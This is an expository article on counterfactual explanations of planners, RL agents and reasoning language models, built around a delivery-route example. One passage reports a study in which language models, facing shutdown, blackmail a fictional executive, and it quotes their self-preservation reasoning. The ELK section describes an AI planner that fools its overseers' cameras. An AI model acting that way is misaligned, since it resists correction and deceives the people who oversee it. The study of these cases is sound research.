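| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.81 → 2.36 | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.19 → 3.15 | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

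Correctness rose for all five models, and accuracy in predicting the destination rose for four. Accuracy in predicting the next action rose for two models and fell for three. Without an explanation, Claude picked the right next action 53% of the time, slightly more often than it did with the AXIS explanations from the two DeepSeek models. Preference fell for three models. Claude often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which human readers might not want.

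The gains in correctness are less certain than they look because AXIS had several attempts and the baseline had one. AXIS produced an explanation in every round, about five on average, and Gyevnár and colleagues report the one with the best combined score for preference and correctness. Taking the best of several attempts raises the score even if the later reruns add nothing, and a user without the expert's account could not tell which round was best. The prediction scores make a fairer comparison because the researchers did not use them to choose the round, but their standard errors are about ten percentage points, so a rise from 59% to 73% for any one model could be chance. Four models improving at the same task is better evidence, although all of them explained the same ten scenarios.

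The paper lists four limitations: the use of a language model as judge, the tendency of language models to go wrong in long exchanges, the lack of comparable systems and of tests outside driving, and the small number of vehicles. It does not list the simulator's accuracy, which mattered little in this experiment because the scenarios were themselves simulated. On a real road, the claim that vehicle 0 would have stayed in its lane without vehicle 1 would depend on how well the simulator predicts both cars, including how its simulated drivers react.

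### Working back to a state where the agent would choose B

A user may care more about what would have made the agent choose action B than about what B would have led to. Users who can't retrain a warehouse robot can still change its surroundings. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of a user who doesn't realise that the colour of a pallet affects what the robot does. A picture of the same scene, with a pallet in a colour that would have led the robot to choose B, shows the user what to change.

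To generate such pictures, Singh and colleagues train two models. The usual world model predicts the next state, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and a reverse world model predicts the earlier one, p(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ). They train the reverse model on the same experience played backwards. When the user names action B, the forward model predicts the state that B would have led to. The reverse model then takes that state and B and generates a state that could have come before.

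Nothing in this procedure states outright that the agent would choose B in the generated state. The training data bring that in. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an earlier state s, given action B and the next state s′, is

p(s | s′, B) ∝ p(s′ | s, B) · π(B | s) · d(s),

where π(B | s) is how often the agent took B in state s during training and d(s) is how often it was in s at all. The middle factor favours states in which the agent tended to choose B, as the explanation requires. The last factor favours familiar states, so the reverse model has little to learn from where the agent rarely went, a weakness that Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Running the policy on the generated state would confirm whether it does pick B.

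Their study used a virtual robot that makes coffee in a small game world with made-up recipes. Seventy people watched it fail in four scenarios. In each, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object, and participants had to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions. A random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the robot's situation. For 37 of the 70, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the robot would have needed to see to act correctly.

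Participants found the cause in 64.86% of cases with the pictures and 26.52% without them. Accuracy was higher with the pictures in every scenario, ranging from 27% (against 3% without) when a non-essential object was missing to 86% (against 33%) when an essential object had moved. Participants took about the same time per scenario, 3.55 minutes with the pictures and 3.68 without, and reported more trust and less effort with the pictures.

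The effect is large, but the robots were unusual. Singh and colleagues trained each one in a single unchanging room so that any alteration would disrupt its behavior. The picture generated to show when a robot would choose B therefore looked much like the original room, and participants could compare it with the altered room to spot the difference. No group in the study saw an ordinary picture of the original room, which might have helped just as much. An agent that can handle many layouts would choose B in many different states, so people might learn less about what matters from one generated picture.

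Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) look for the state directly. In *GANterfactual-RL*, they train an image generator to change the current state as little as possible while making the agent pick the desired action, much as Wachter and colleagues alter a loan application. In one Pacman example, the agent doesn't take the shortest route to a pill. When the generator removes a ghost from the picture, the agent takes that route, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost rather than overlooking the route.

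A small change to a picture can still be impossible to bring about. In Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, the program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one where the agent would choose B. It minimises

L = αR + βF + γS,

where α, β and γ are weights. R is the number of actions needed, F is one minus the probability that the agent would itself take them, and S is one minus the probability that the agent will choose B on arrival. F guards against misleading answers. If an agent always picks up the blue key, it is little use to learn that it would have headed for the door after picking up the red one. This search brings back the forward rollout, with the forced actions now serving to reach a state in which the agent agrees with the user.

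### Resampling a plan written in words

Language models increasingly act as planners and write out their reasoning before they decide. This text may contain predictions ("the South road will be slow today"), intentions and calculations. There is no separate planning model in which to force an action, so researchers can change the text instead. They cut it off at some sentence, replace or remove that sentence, and have the model rewrite the rest many times to see how often the decision changes.

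Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, do this for every sentence in a piece of reasoning. For sentence Sᵢ they generate 100 continuations that keep it and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes a different sentence Tᵢ in its place. They discard cases where Tᵢ means much the same as Sᵢ. The importance of the sentence is

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(answer | Tᵢ instead of Sᵢ) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ) ],

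where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are the same. Suppose a language model is choosing the van's route. With the sentence "the South road will be slow today", 80 of 100 continuations end in North, and with other sentences in its place only 50 do. The importance is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the measure to 20 solutions, half of them correct, that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote for ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences in which the model set out a plan or backtracked mattered more than those in which it recalled facts or did calculations. One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. Most continuations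 from that sentence reached the correct answer, 19.

An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. This method misses the effect of the thirteenth sentence, because the model has not yet done the conversion that the sentence proposes. Its horizon is too short, like that of the dispatcher who stops her simulation after ten minutes. Letting the reasoning run to its end solves this, but testing all 144 sentences in an average solution would then take about 14,400 continuations that keep the sentence being tested and as many that don't.

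Later text can also undo a change, just as the van turns round. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that a deleted idea often came back a few sentences later. They resampled until it did not return, counted the attempts, and measured the effect on the decision only in those continuations. Their main test was set in a fictional company, where an AI assistant reads that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. They collected reasoning from four language models that went on to blackmail him.

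Some of that reasoning contained sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These were the easiest to remove, and removing them barely affected the decision, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two equally likely options, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. A user who read the reasoning would probably have concluded that self-preservation was the motive. Macar and colleagues treat this result as a failure to find an effect, not as proof that the motive is absent, since something can influence a model without appearing in a particular sentence.

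They also found that the effect of replacement text depends on who wrote it. When they inserted their own sentences to discourage blackmail, the blackmail rate hardly changed. When they had the model generate many sentences and kept those with the same meaning, the effects were much larger, and some kinds of sentence stopped blackmail altogether. Models tend to ignore or overwrite text that doesn't fit what they were writing. A user who types in her own objection and sees no change may therefore conclude that the objection doesn't matter, when the model has only ignored a sentence that didn't fit.

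### When the text affects the decision

The position of a sentence also matters, because a model may settle on a decision long before it stops writing. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the language model gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They forced it to choose a direction at many points in its reasoning. The probability of the direction it eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the text to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median case, the preferred direction stopped changing about halfway through. When they gave the model the beginning of the reasoning from another decision, the forced choice followed that text.

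Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, report the same pattern across several families of reasoning models, but they found that the change is sharp and often happens within a single step. Okcu and colleagues found it gradual, with an average of six changes of preference before the last. In either case, removing a sentence from the second half may have no effect, even if that sentence states the consideration that decided the matter earlier.

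A strong effect can be just as hard to interpret. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests a driving model that takes a view of the road as input, writes its reasoning and then gives a direction. The model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong directions, was 72.14%. Replacing its reasoning with an unrelated text lowered the score to 11.84%, and randomly inverting the directions in its reasoning lowered it to 16.80%. The same changes had little effect on a second task, plotting a path, where the average error rose from 1.83 metres to 2.00 and 1.88 respectively.

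The model clearly follows the direction named in the text. But a text that ends in "turn left" already contains the decision, so changing that word doesn't show that the reasons before it had any influence. A version trained to answer without written reasoning scored 73.49%, so the text was not needed for good decisions. Lin and colleagues got their best score, 74.50%, with a version that decides first and explains afterwards. Editing that version's explanation cannot change the decision, which has already been made.

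A whole plan can return after it is removed, just as a single idea can. *From Plan to Action* (2026), a study of agents that repair software, found that agents with no written plan still went through phases of the standard one, so leaving out the plan doesn't produce an agent that works without it. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) replays the same history of actions with and without the written plan and compares the model's internal activity. The two versions also differ in length and layout, and the paper notes that isolating the effect of the plan's content would take further controls, such as filler of equal length or the same plan in shuffled order.

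All these experiments measure how much the text affects the decision, but they don't test whether the text's predictions are true. If a language model writes that the South road is closed and therefore picks North, resampling may show that this sentence determined the choice, but the result would be the same if the road were open. AXIS, by contrast, runs its alternatives through a simulator, which can show that a sentence about the consequences of staying in lane is wrong.

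A correct prediction may have no effect on what the model does. In three of Okcu and colleagues' cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, in answer to a separate question, that the way was blocked. The researchers could tell the report was correct because they knew what every move in the grid would do. To check a prediction about the South road, someone would have to find out whether the road was open.

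## What a rerun shows about the model and what it shows about the world

Suppose a bypass around the villages on the South road opened last month, and vans now reach the customer that way in 40 minutes. The delivery firm's model is still based on older trips. If the dispatcher forces the South road, the rerun returns 57.6 minutes, the same as before the bypass and still 15.2 minutes longer than North. She can correctly conclude that the system recommended North because its model predicts a later arrival by South. But she would be wrong to conclude that a van sent South would actually arrive later, because South is now 2.4 minutes faster.

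### Two claims and their premises

The claim about the system rests on three premises:

1. The rerun predicts a later arrival by South than by North.
2. The rerun uses the same model, starting state and objective as the original run.
3. The planner's choice depends on these predictions, so it would have recommended South if the model had predicted an earlier arrival that way.

The claim about the roads rests on two:

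1. The rerun predicts a later arrival by South than by North.
2. The model is right about both roads when the dispatcher sends a van down them.

The argument about the system holds even if the model is wrong, but the argument about the roads requires the model at least to rank the two roads correctly. The model also has to be right about vans that someone sends South on purpose, and past trips may not show this if drivers used that road mainly on unusual days. The argument about the roads doesn't depend on which model produced the recommendation, so another company's traffic model would work just as well if its predictions were right.

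Either claim can therefore be true without the other. With the bypass open, the claim about the system is true but the claim about the roads is false. The reverse could have happened before the bypass opened if the software had returned the first route it found that took less than an hour. If it had tried North first, it would have recommended North whatever the model predicted for South, so the claim about the system would have been false even though South really was slower.

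The loan explanations of Wachter and colleagues support only claims about the lender's system. If the system rated an applicant as more creditworthy because he is a Capricorn, it would be true that it would have rated him lower had he been born in June, even though his birthday doesn't affect whether he repays his debts.

### Whether the rerun repeats the original computation

Keeping the model and the starting state the same is mostly record-keeping, but it needs attention because models change. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that lenders routinely retrain their credit-scoring models, so an explanation may be out of date by the time an applicant acts on it. They report a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat the explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who made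 the stated change would get the loan even if the model had since changed. A bank can keep such a promise because it decides whether to lend, but a delivery firm can't make the same promise about the South road because it doesn't control the road.

Establishing that the planner's choice depended on the predictions is harder. A rerun is a new computation started after the recommendation, and the original search may never have considered South. Krarup and colleagues state that their explanations cannot directly address questions about the planning process. The explanations cover what the model allows and what the plan costs, but not how the planner found the plan.

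This gap is small for a planner that guarantees an optimal plan. Such a planner must rule out South before it returns North as the best route, even if it only checks that every route through the South must take too long. A planner that returns the best plan it finds in a few minutes may not have ruled out South at all. For example, when Krarup and colleagues' constraints led to better plans than the original, the system can't have rejected those plans because its model predicted worse results.

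The gap is wider for agents that act on learned values. The driving agent in the COViz videos chose its lane using estimates it had learned in training. The simulator then showed where another choice would have led, but the agent had not used the simulator to make its decision.

A direct test is to rerun the planner with the model's estimate for South lowered below 42.4 minutes. If the planner switches to South, the recommendation depended on that estimate. If it still recommends North, something else determined the choice, such as a fixed order of search. This test can support the claim about the system without anyone driving to the customer.

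### A model's agreement with itself

To support the claim about the roads, the dispatcher needs evidence beyond the rerun that the model is right, because the rerun relies on the same assumptions as the recommendation. If the planner is optimal, forcing South in the same model cannot produce a better result, whatever the real road is like.

Bayes' rule makes the point exact. Let H be the hypothesis that South really is slower, and let E be the result that the rerun predicts a later arrival by South. After seeing E, the dispatcher should update her odds as follows:

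P(H | E) / P(¬H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)] × P(H) / P(¬H).

The user already knows that an optimal planner has recommended North. Unless the two routes tie, a rerun that forces the planner to take South will therefore show South as slower, whether or not it is slower in reality. If she was 80% confident before the rerun that South was slower, she should still be 80% confident afterwards. Ten more reruns with ten other routes would not change this.

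If the planner can miss good plans, a rerun that finds nothing faster gives the dispatcher some reassurance that the first search didn't miss a faster plan. She still learns nothing about the bypass itself, because both runs use the same outdated travel times.

She can learn more from the size of the contrast than from its direction. Suppose the firm has compared past predictions with actual trips and found that the predicted difference between two roads is rarely off by more than ten minutes. A predicted gap of 15.2 minutes would then be good evidence that South is slower, and a gap of one minute would be weak evidence. These conclusions depend on the comparison with actual trips and the quality of its data, so using trips from before the bypass would give her false confidence.

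### Finding errors through implausible predictions

Defenders of reruns can accept all this and still find a wrong model useful. If the rerun shows the predicted journey step by step, the dispatcher will see the van slow to 32 km/h in a village that vans no longer pass through. She knows about the bypass, so she can tell which assumption is out of date. The 57.6-minute total alone would not have helped her find it. This answers the charge of circularity, because the evidence against the model comes from her own knowledge, and the rerun only shows her where to apply it.

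Krarup and colleagues describe something similar in a project to automate drilling with a planner. During early development, users mostly asked about the model as a whole, to check that it was correct. Once they trusted it, they asked more about particular actions and the alternatives to them. Krarup and colleagues also allow that a user may finish a series of reruns convinced that her own plan is better than any the planner produced.

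This use of reruns depends on the user knowing something the model lacks. A new dispatcher who has never heard of the bypass will find the slow journey through the villages plausible. Even experts find omissions harder to notice than false predictions. If the model doesn't include flooding, no rerun will show a flooded road, and the user has to notice its absence. Baier and colleagues list as an open question how a system should account for events its model did not capture, such as side effects of its own actions.

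Sometimes the user is wrong and the strange prediction is correct. A system that changes its model after every objection would make the model worse in these cases. Someone has to find out where the user's model and the planner's model differ, and decide which to correct.

### Model reconciliation

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, developed a method for finding the differences that matter. They start from the idea that a user judges a plan by her own model of the task. Let Mᴿ be the planner's model, Mᴴ the user's model, C(π, M) the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) the lowest possible cost in that model. A plan π* needs explaining when it is optimal for the planner but not for the user:

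C(π*, Mᴿ) = C*(Mᴿ), but C(π*, Mᴴ) > C*(Mᴴ).

The shortest complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections to Mᴴ that makes π* optimal there as well.

Their example is a robot called Fetch that has to carry a block from one place to another. Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. Its plan has four steps: pick up the block, tuck, move, put down the block. The user doesn't know that Fetch could fall, so she expects a three-step plan without the tuck. If every step costs 1, the best plan in her model costs 3 and the robot's plan costs 4. A single correction, "moving requires a tucked arm", makes her three-step plan impossible and leaves the robot's plan as the best one.

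If the user forbade the tuck and reran the planner, it could look for another way to lower the torso, but it would find no plan, because the arm must be tucked before the robot can move. The rerun would show her that the step is necessary, while the correction also explains why.

Short explanations can stop working when the user learns more. Suppose she later learns that the robot must also lower its torso before moving, but doesn't know that tucking does this automatically. The plan will seem to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second type of explanation that still holds whatever else the user learns about the planner's model. For Fetch it has two parts: tucking also lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso.

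To find the shortest explanation, a program starts from the user's model and tries corrections until the plan becomes optimal. In tests on randomly damaged models, two or three corrections were enough for four block-stacking problems where the two models differed in ten places. In a delivery domain with five differences, the program needed four or all five. For one block-stacking problem, the search took 18.2 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

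Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to move the user's model towards the planner's, partly because a planner free to suggest other changes could give the user explanations that are false according to its own model. They mention that a user might negotiate a change to the planner's model, but they don't develop a way to do it. With the bypass open, their method would give the dispatcher a travel time of 57.6 minutes for the South road, which would replace her true belief with a false one if she accepted it.

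Later work has largely kept the planner's model as the standard. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) defends this by arguing that the explanation comes from the agent's perspective, so it is reasonable to assume that the agent "thinks" its model is correct. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as an update that makes the robot's optimal plan optimal in the user's model too. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), which covers systems that combine separate steps with continuous motion, gives a procedure in which the user proposes a route and the program looks for the first link missing from the agent's map. The program deletes that link from the user's map, and the two repeat this until the user has no routes left to propose. This works if the user doesn't know that a place is inaccessible,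 which is the case the procedure is meant for. If the user knows about a new road that the agent's map lacks, the procedure deletes that road from the user's map.

Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, reverses the roles: his logic treats the user's knowledge as the truth about the world, and the user corrects the agent's missing or false beliefs. This would suit the dispatcher who knows about the bypass, but not the user who doesn't know why Fetch tucks in its arm. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) assumes that neither side fully knows the truth. The human and the robot exchange explanations, and the paper proposes measuring both how accurate each model becomes and how closely the two agree. These measures can differ because two models can agree on something false.

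All these methods also need a way to find out what the user thinks. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that people can't realistically state their whole mental model to a robot, and may not realise that the robot doesn't know about an object or an action. A dispatcher who assumes that everyone has heard of the bypass would have no reason to mention it.

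### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who explain single predictions have had a parallel dispute about Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features. To compute them, a program reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the expected output changes when each one appears. At every stage, it has to fill in the features it hasn't revealed yet. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways of doing this. If S is the set of known features, with values x_S, then the expected output of model f is either

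v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] or v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

The first version, called observational, fills in values that usually occur together with the known ones. The second, called interventional, fills in values without regard to those links. The intervention changes only the model's inputs, not anything in the world.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts whether people will die within five years. It uses age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The interventional version therefore gives body mass index no importance, while the observational version gives it some because it is correlated with features the model uses.

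Some researchers object that the observational version gives credit to features the model ignores, while others object that the interventional version tests the model on impossible combinations of values. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on what the user wants to know. In their first case, rejected loan applicants want to change the lender's decision. The researchers let simulated applicants change as many as ten features to their average values, in the order each version ranked them. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much more than following the observational one. They measured this risk with the lender's model, which is the right measure when that model makes the decision.

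In the other case, biologists want to know which genes affect how patients respond to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, so they knew the right answer. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes. The trained model used a few genes from each correlated group, and some of the genes it didn't use were among those that determined the response. Researchers still use the distinction. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares both versions on four prediction tasks with US census data.

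The loan applicants need a claim about the system, and explanations that are true to the model provide it. Explanations that are true to the data, however, do not provide the claim about the world. They credit any gene that is correlated with the response, whether or not the gene affects the response. This helps biologists choose which genes to test in the laboratory, but they still have to do the tests. Similarly, an explanation could be true to the firm's records of the South road but wrong about the road since the bypass opened.

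Even an explanation that is true to the model can be poor advice. Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind explanations such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned more":

- Each change to a feature corresponds to something that the person can do.
- The spread of values in the training data shows how changes to different features compare in size.
- The change has no important effects on other parts of the person's life.
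- The model stays the same over time, responds in one direction as a feature increases, and gives a yes-or-no answer.

They illustrate the first with a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who is told to earn more might take a better-paid job. His income rises, but his length of employment drops to zero, and the lender may reject him again. If he waits for a raise in his present job, both features improve, and he may qualify with a smaller increase than the one in the explanation. The explanation changed his income and held his length of employment fixed, but either option would change both.

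A planning model avoids much of this problem because it describes actions directly, and the dispatcher can't change "minutes on the South road" without sending a van there. But the model can still leave out other effects. For example, the South road may be better for the parcel but leave the driver too far from his next job.

### The diamond in the vault

So far, the claim about the roads has failed because the model made wrong predictions, but it can also fail when every prediction is right. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety, shows how with a thought experiment. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted results look good on those sensors. In the best-known version, the cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and an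 AI system controls devices that can stop a robber.

Suppose the planner has three options, and the model predicts the camera view correctly for each.

| Plan | The diamond | The camera view |
|---|---|---|
| Trap the robber | Stays in the vault | A diamond on its stand |
| Put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera | Is gone | A diamond on its stand |
| Do nothing | Is gone | An empty stand |

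If the picture takes less effort than the trap, the planner will recommend the picture. If a guard asks "Why not do nothing?", a rerun will show that the stand would then appear empty. This prediction is correct, but it makes doing nothing look worse than using the picture, even though the diamond is gone either way. If the guard asks "Why not trap the robber?", the rerun will show the same view as the picture, but with more effort. It won't show that the trap saves the diamond, which is the only difference the guard cares about.

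The premise that the model is right about both actions therefore has to cover the outcome that matters to the user, not only the measurement. The guard also can't rely on spotting implausible predictions, as the dispatcher did. The planner has searched for a plan whose predicted view looks right, so an expert who watched the predicted video would find nothing to object to.

The model may still contain the information. To predict the view after someone has put up the picture, it may have to represent the picture itself. Christiano and colleagues describe the model as "knowing" facts that the cameras don't show, and they look for a way to train a system to report them. This is difficult because people have to reward the system for correct answers, and *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* points out that these people rely on cameras too. If the tampering fools them, they will mark the honest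 answer as wrong. The Alignment Research Center's later article *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* adds the case of a thief who leaves a fake diamond behind.

The delivery firm could have a milder form of this problem. If its travel times come from drivers' scans, and drivers on the North road scan their parcels before reaching the customer, a rerun will correctly predict an earlier scan on the North road. To find out which van arrives first, the firm would need another measurement, such as the vans' recorded positions.

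### How people interpret what-if explanations

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people make these distinctions unprompted. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The questions covered nine factors, including his education, an office plant, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom's salary was below £30,000. A third group also saw a what-if explanation for each factor, such as that the AI system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

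Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would recommend each change to Tom in the hope of raising his salary. The group with explanations gave significantly higher ratings than either of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.74). The explanations did not significantly change how well people thought the factors predicted salary (p = 0.36, compared with the group that saw only the prediction). They also did not significantly change the recommendations on education and choice of sector, which people already rated highly. The ratings rose for the other factors, where a causal effect was less plausible.

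A second experiment with 271 people reproduced the main result and tested a warning. Some participants read that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations did not show what causes higher salaries. The warning lowered ratings among people who saw explanations (p = 0.01), and their ratings no longer differed significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction. The warning had no significant effect in the other groups.

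Tešić and Hahn report a small effect in the first experiment, 0.03 on a scale where 1 would mean that the groups accounted for all the variation in ratings. That figure is consistent with a test that treated all 837 ratings as independent, although each person gave nine, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty. The explanations also gave people more information, because they showed that each factor alone could change the prediction, while people without explanations read that they didn't know how much each factor mattered to the AI. No group received the same information in another form, so the experiments can't separate the effect of learning that a factor mattered from the effect of the what-if wording.

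These results probably apply to planning reruns too, though the experiments didn't show participants any. "A van sent South would arrive 15.2 minutes later" sounds like a statement about the road because it doesn't mention a prediction, as "The AI would have predicted a higher salary" does. A useful warning would have to be more specific than a reminder about correlation. For the dispatcher, it could give the date of the latest trip in the data.

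Designers may overlook the possibility that a clear, consistent simulation is wrong about the world. Microsoft's guidance on what-if explanations recommends letting users change things they can realistically control, and lists five common pitfalls. These include unclear cause and effect in the simulation and inconsistent results, but not this problem.

Tešić and Hahn measured what people would recommend to Tom, not how often they would follow a bad recommendation from the system. To measure reliance on a planner, researchers would have to give people both correct and incorrect recommendations, with and without reruns. If reruns made people accept both kinds more often, they would be increasing trust without helping anyone spot the mistakes.

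## Observing an action in data and imposing it in a rerun

The firm's model can rank the roads wrongly even if the roads haven't changed. Its travel times come from trips on which dispatchers chose the road, but a rerun uses them to predict how long a trip takes when someone forces the choice. These are different quantities, and in the delivery example they rank the roads in opposite orders.

### The dispatchers' logs

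Suppose there is no bypass, and half of all days are bad, with ice or heavy traffic on both roads. On an ordinary day the North road takes 40 minutes and the South road 36. On a bad day they take 64 and 60, so South is four minutes faster every day. The dispatchers checked the weather and traffic each morning. On bad days they usually chose South, because a stranded driver can find help in the villages. On ordinary days they mostly chose the slower North road, because it is easier to drive. The table shows 1,000 days of trips. The firm's logs record the roads and times, but not which days were bad.

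| | Ordinary days | Bad days | Average in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 450 trips of 40 minutes | 50 trips of 64 minutes | 42.4 minutes |
| South | 50 trips of 36 minutes | 450 trips of 60 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

The last column contains the two figures in the firm's planning model. South looks slower because nine in ten of its trips were on bad days.

Statisticians write P(outcome | action) for the distribution of outcomes on the occasions when the action happened. P(outcome | do(action)), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the distribution that would result if someone set the action from outside on every occasion, whatever would normally have determined it. For the average travel time T, the first kind of quantity is

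E[T | North] = 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 64 = 42.4 and E[T | South] = 0.1 × 36 + 0.9 × 60 = 57.6,

and the second is

E[T | do(North)] = 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 64 = 52 and E[T | do(South)] = 0.5 × 36 + 0.5 × 60 = 48.

Both calculations use the same four travel times but weight them differently. With c for the day's conditions, a for the road and t for the time, the general formulas are

P(t | a) = Σ_c P(t | a, c) P(c | a) and P(t | do(a)) = Σ_c P(t | a, c) P(c).

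Averaging over the logs weights each weather condition by how common it was among trips on that road. Ordering a van onto a road doesn't change the weather, so the second formula weights each condition by how common it is among all days.

The rerun therefore reports that South is 15.2 minutes slower, when forcing South would actually save four minutes on average. The explanation has the wrong sign. A bad day adds 24 minutes on either road, and bad days make up 90% of South trips but only 10% of North trips, so

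15.2 = −4 + 24 × (0.9 − 0.1).

The last term comes from confounding, because an unrecorded factor influenced both which road the dispatchers chose and how long the trip took. Even a weak preference can reverse the ranking. South would still look slower in the logs if the dispatchers had chosen it on 59% of bad days and 41% of ordinary ones. Collecting ten times as many trips would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the confounding.

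The usual notation for planning models doesn't show whether an action was observed or imposed. *World Models*, like Zhu, puts an ordinary conditioning bar before the state and action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that a useful model must predict how the environment changes "under intervention", not only how observations vary together. Fitting a model to past trips gives the probability of an outcome when a road was observed to be taken, written with the bar alone, but a planner that compares roads needs the probability when the road is imposed, written with do.

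### When logs are enough

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) states two conditions under which a model trained on logs does predict the average effect of an imposed action. One is that there is no hidden confounding: for cases with the same model inputs, knowing which action someone took gives no further information about how either action would turn out. The other is overlap, which means that the logs contain every action a user may ask about, at every value of the inputs. If z stands for the inputs and Y(a) for the outcome under action a, the model's prediction then equals

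μ(z, a) = E[Y(a) | Z = z],

and subtracting two predictions gives the average effect of changing the action. This is an average over all mornings with the same inputs, so it still doesn't determine what the other road would have done on one particular morning.

If the firm had recorded the conditions, it could correct its figures by averaging separately over ordinary and bad days and giving each average a weight of one half, as in the calculation of 52 and 48. It could also weight each trip by 1 divided by the probability that a dispatcher would choose that road in those conditions. The 50 South trips on ordinary days would then count ten times each and the 450 on bad days 1.11 times each, so both groups would represent 500 days and the weighted average would be 48 minutes. Without a record of the conditions, the firm can only use the overall probability of choosing South, which is 0.5. Every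 South trip then counts twice, and the average is 57.6 minutes again.

Besides recording the conditions, the logs would need overlap, meaning vans sent both North and South under the same conditions. If the dispatchers had sent every van South on bad days, the logs would contain no times for North on those days. The model would still return a number if someone forced North on a bad day, but it would come from ordinary days or from the form of the model's equations.

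It is hard to be sure that the data include everything relevant. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a fleet whose drivers know how old their brake pads are. Hard braking stops a car with new pads but makes one with old pads skid, so drivers with old pads brake gently. The data don't include the age of the pads, so hard braking looks safe for the whole fleet. The fleet's owner could start recording it, but the weather or other factors might have the same effect.

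A randomised trial removes confounding by design. Confounding is also absent if the recorded state and the action completely determine what happens next, which Cornish and colleagues think may be reasonable to assume in some low-level physics and engineering problems. It is absent too if the system chooses its own actions using only recorded inputs, because the hidden factor then cannot influence the choice. If the firm let its planner pick every road, the dispatchers would not influence new trips. But the planner would always pick North, so the logs would have no new South trips and there would be no overlap.

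### The AI Clinician

A planning model for treating sepsis shows how hard it is to meet both conditions in practice. Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree on the best balance. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that learned a strategy from hospital records.

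They used 17,083 intensive-care admissions from a Boston teaching hospital. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps, described each step by 48 variables, and grouped similar steps into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. For each state s and action a, they counted where patients went next:

T(s′ | s, a) = (moves from s to s′ after doctors chose a) / (times doctors chose a in s).

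They left out moves that occurred fewer than five times. The model received 100 points if a patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. A planning procedure then found the action with the highest expected score in each state.

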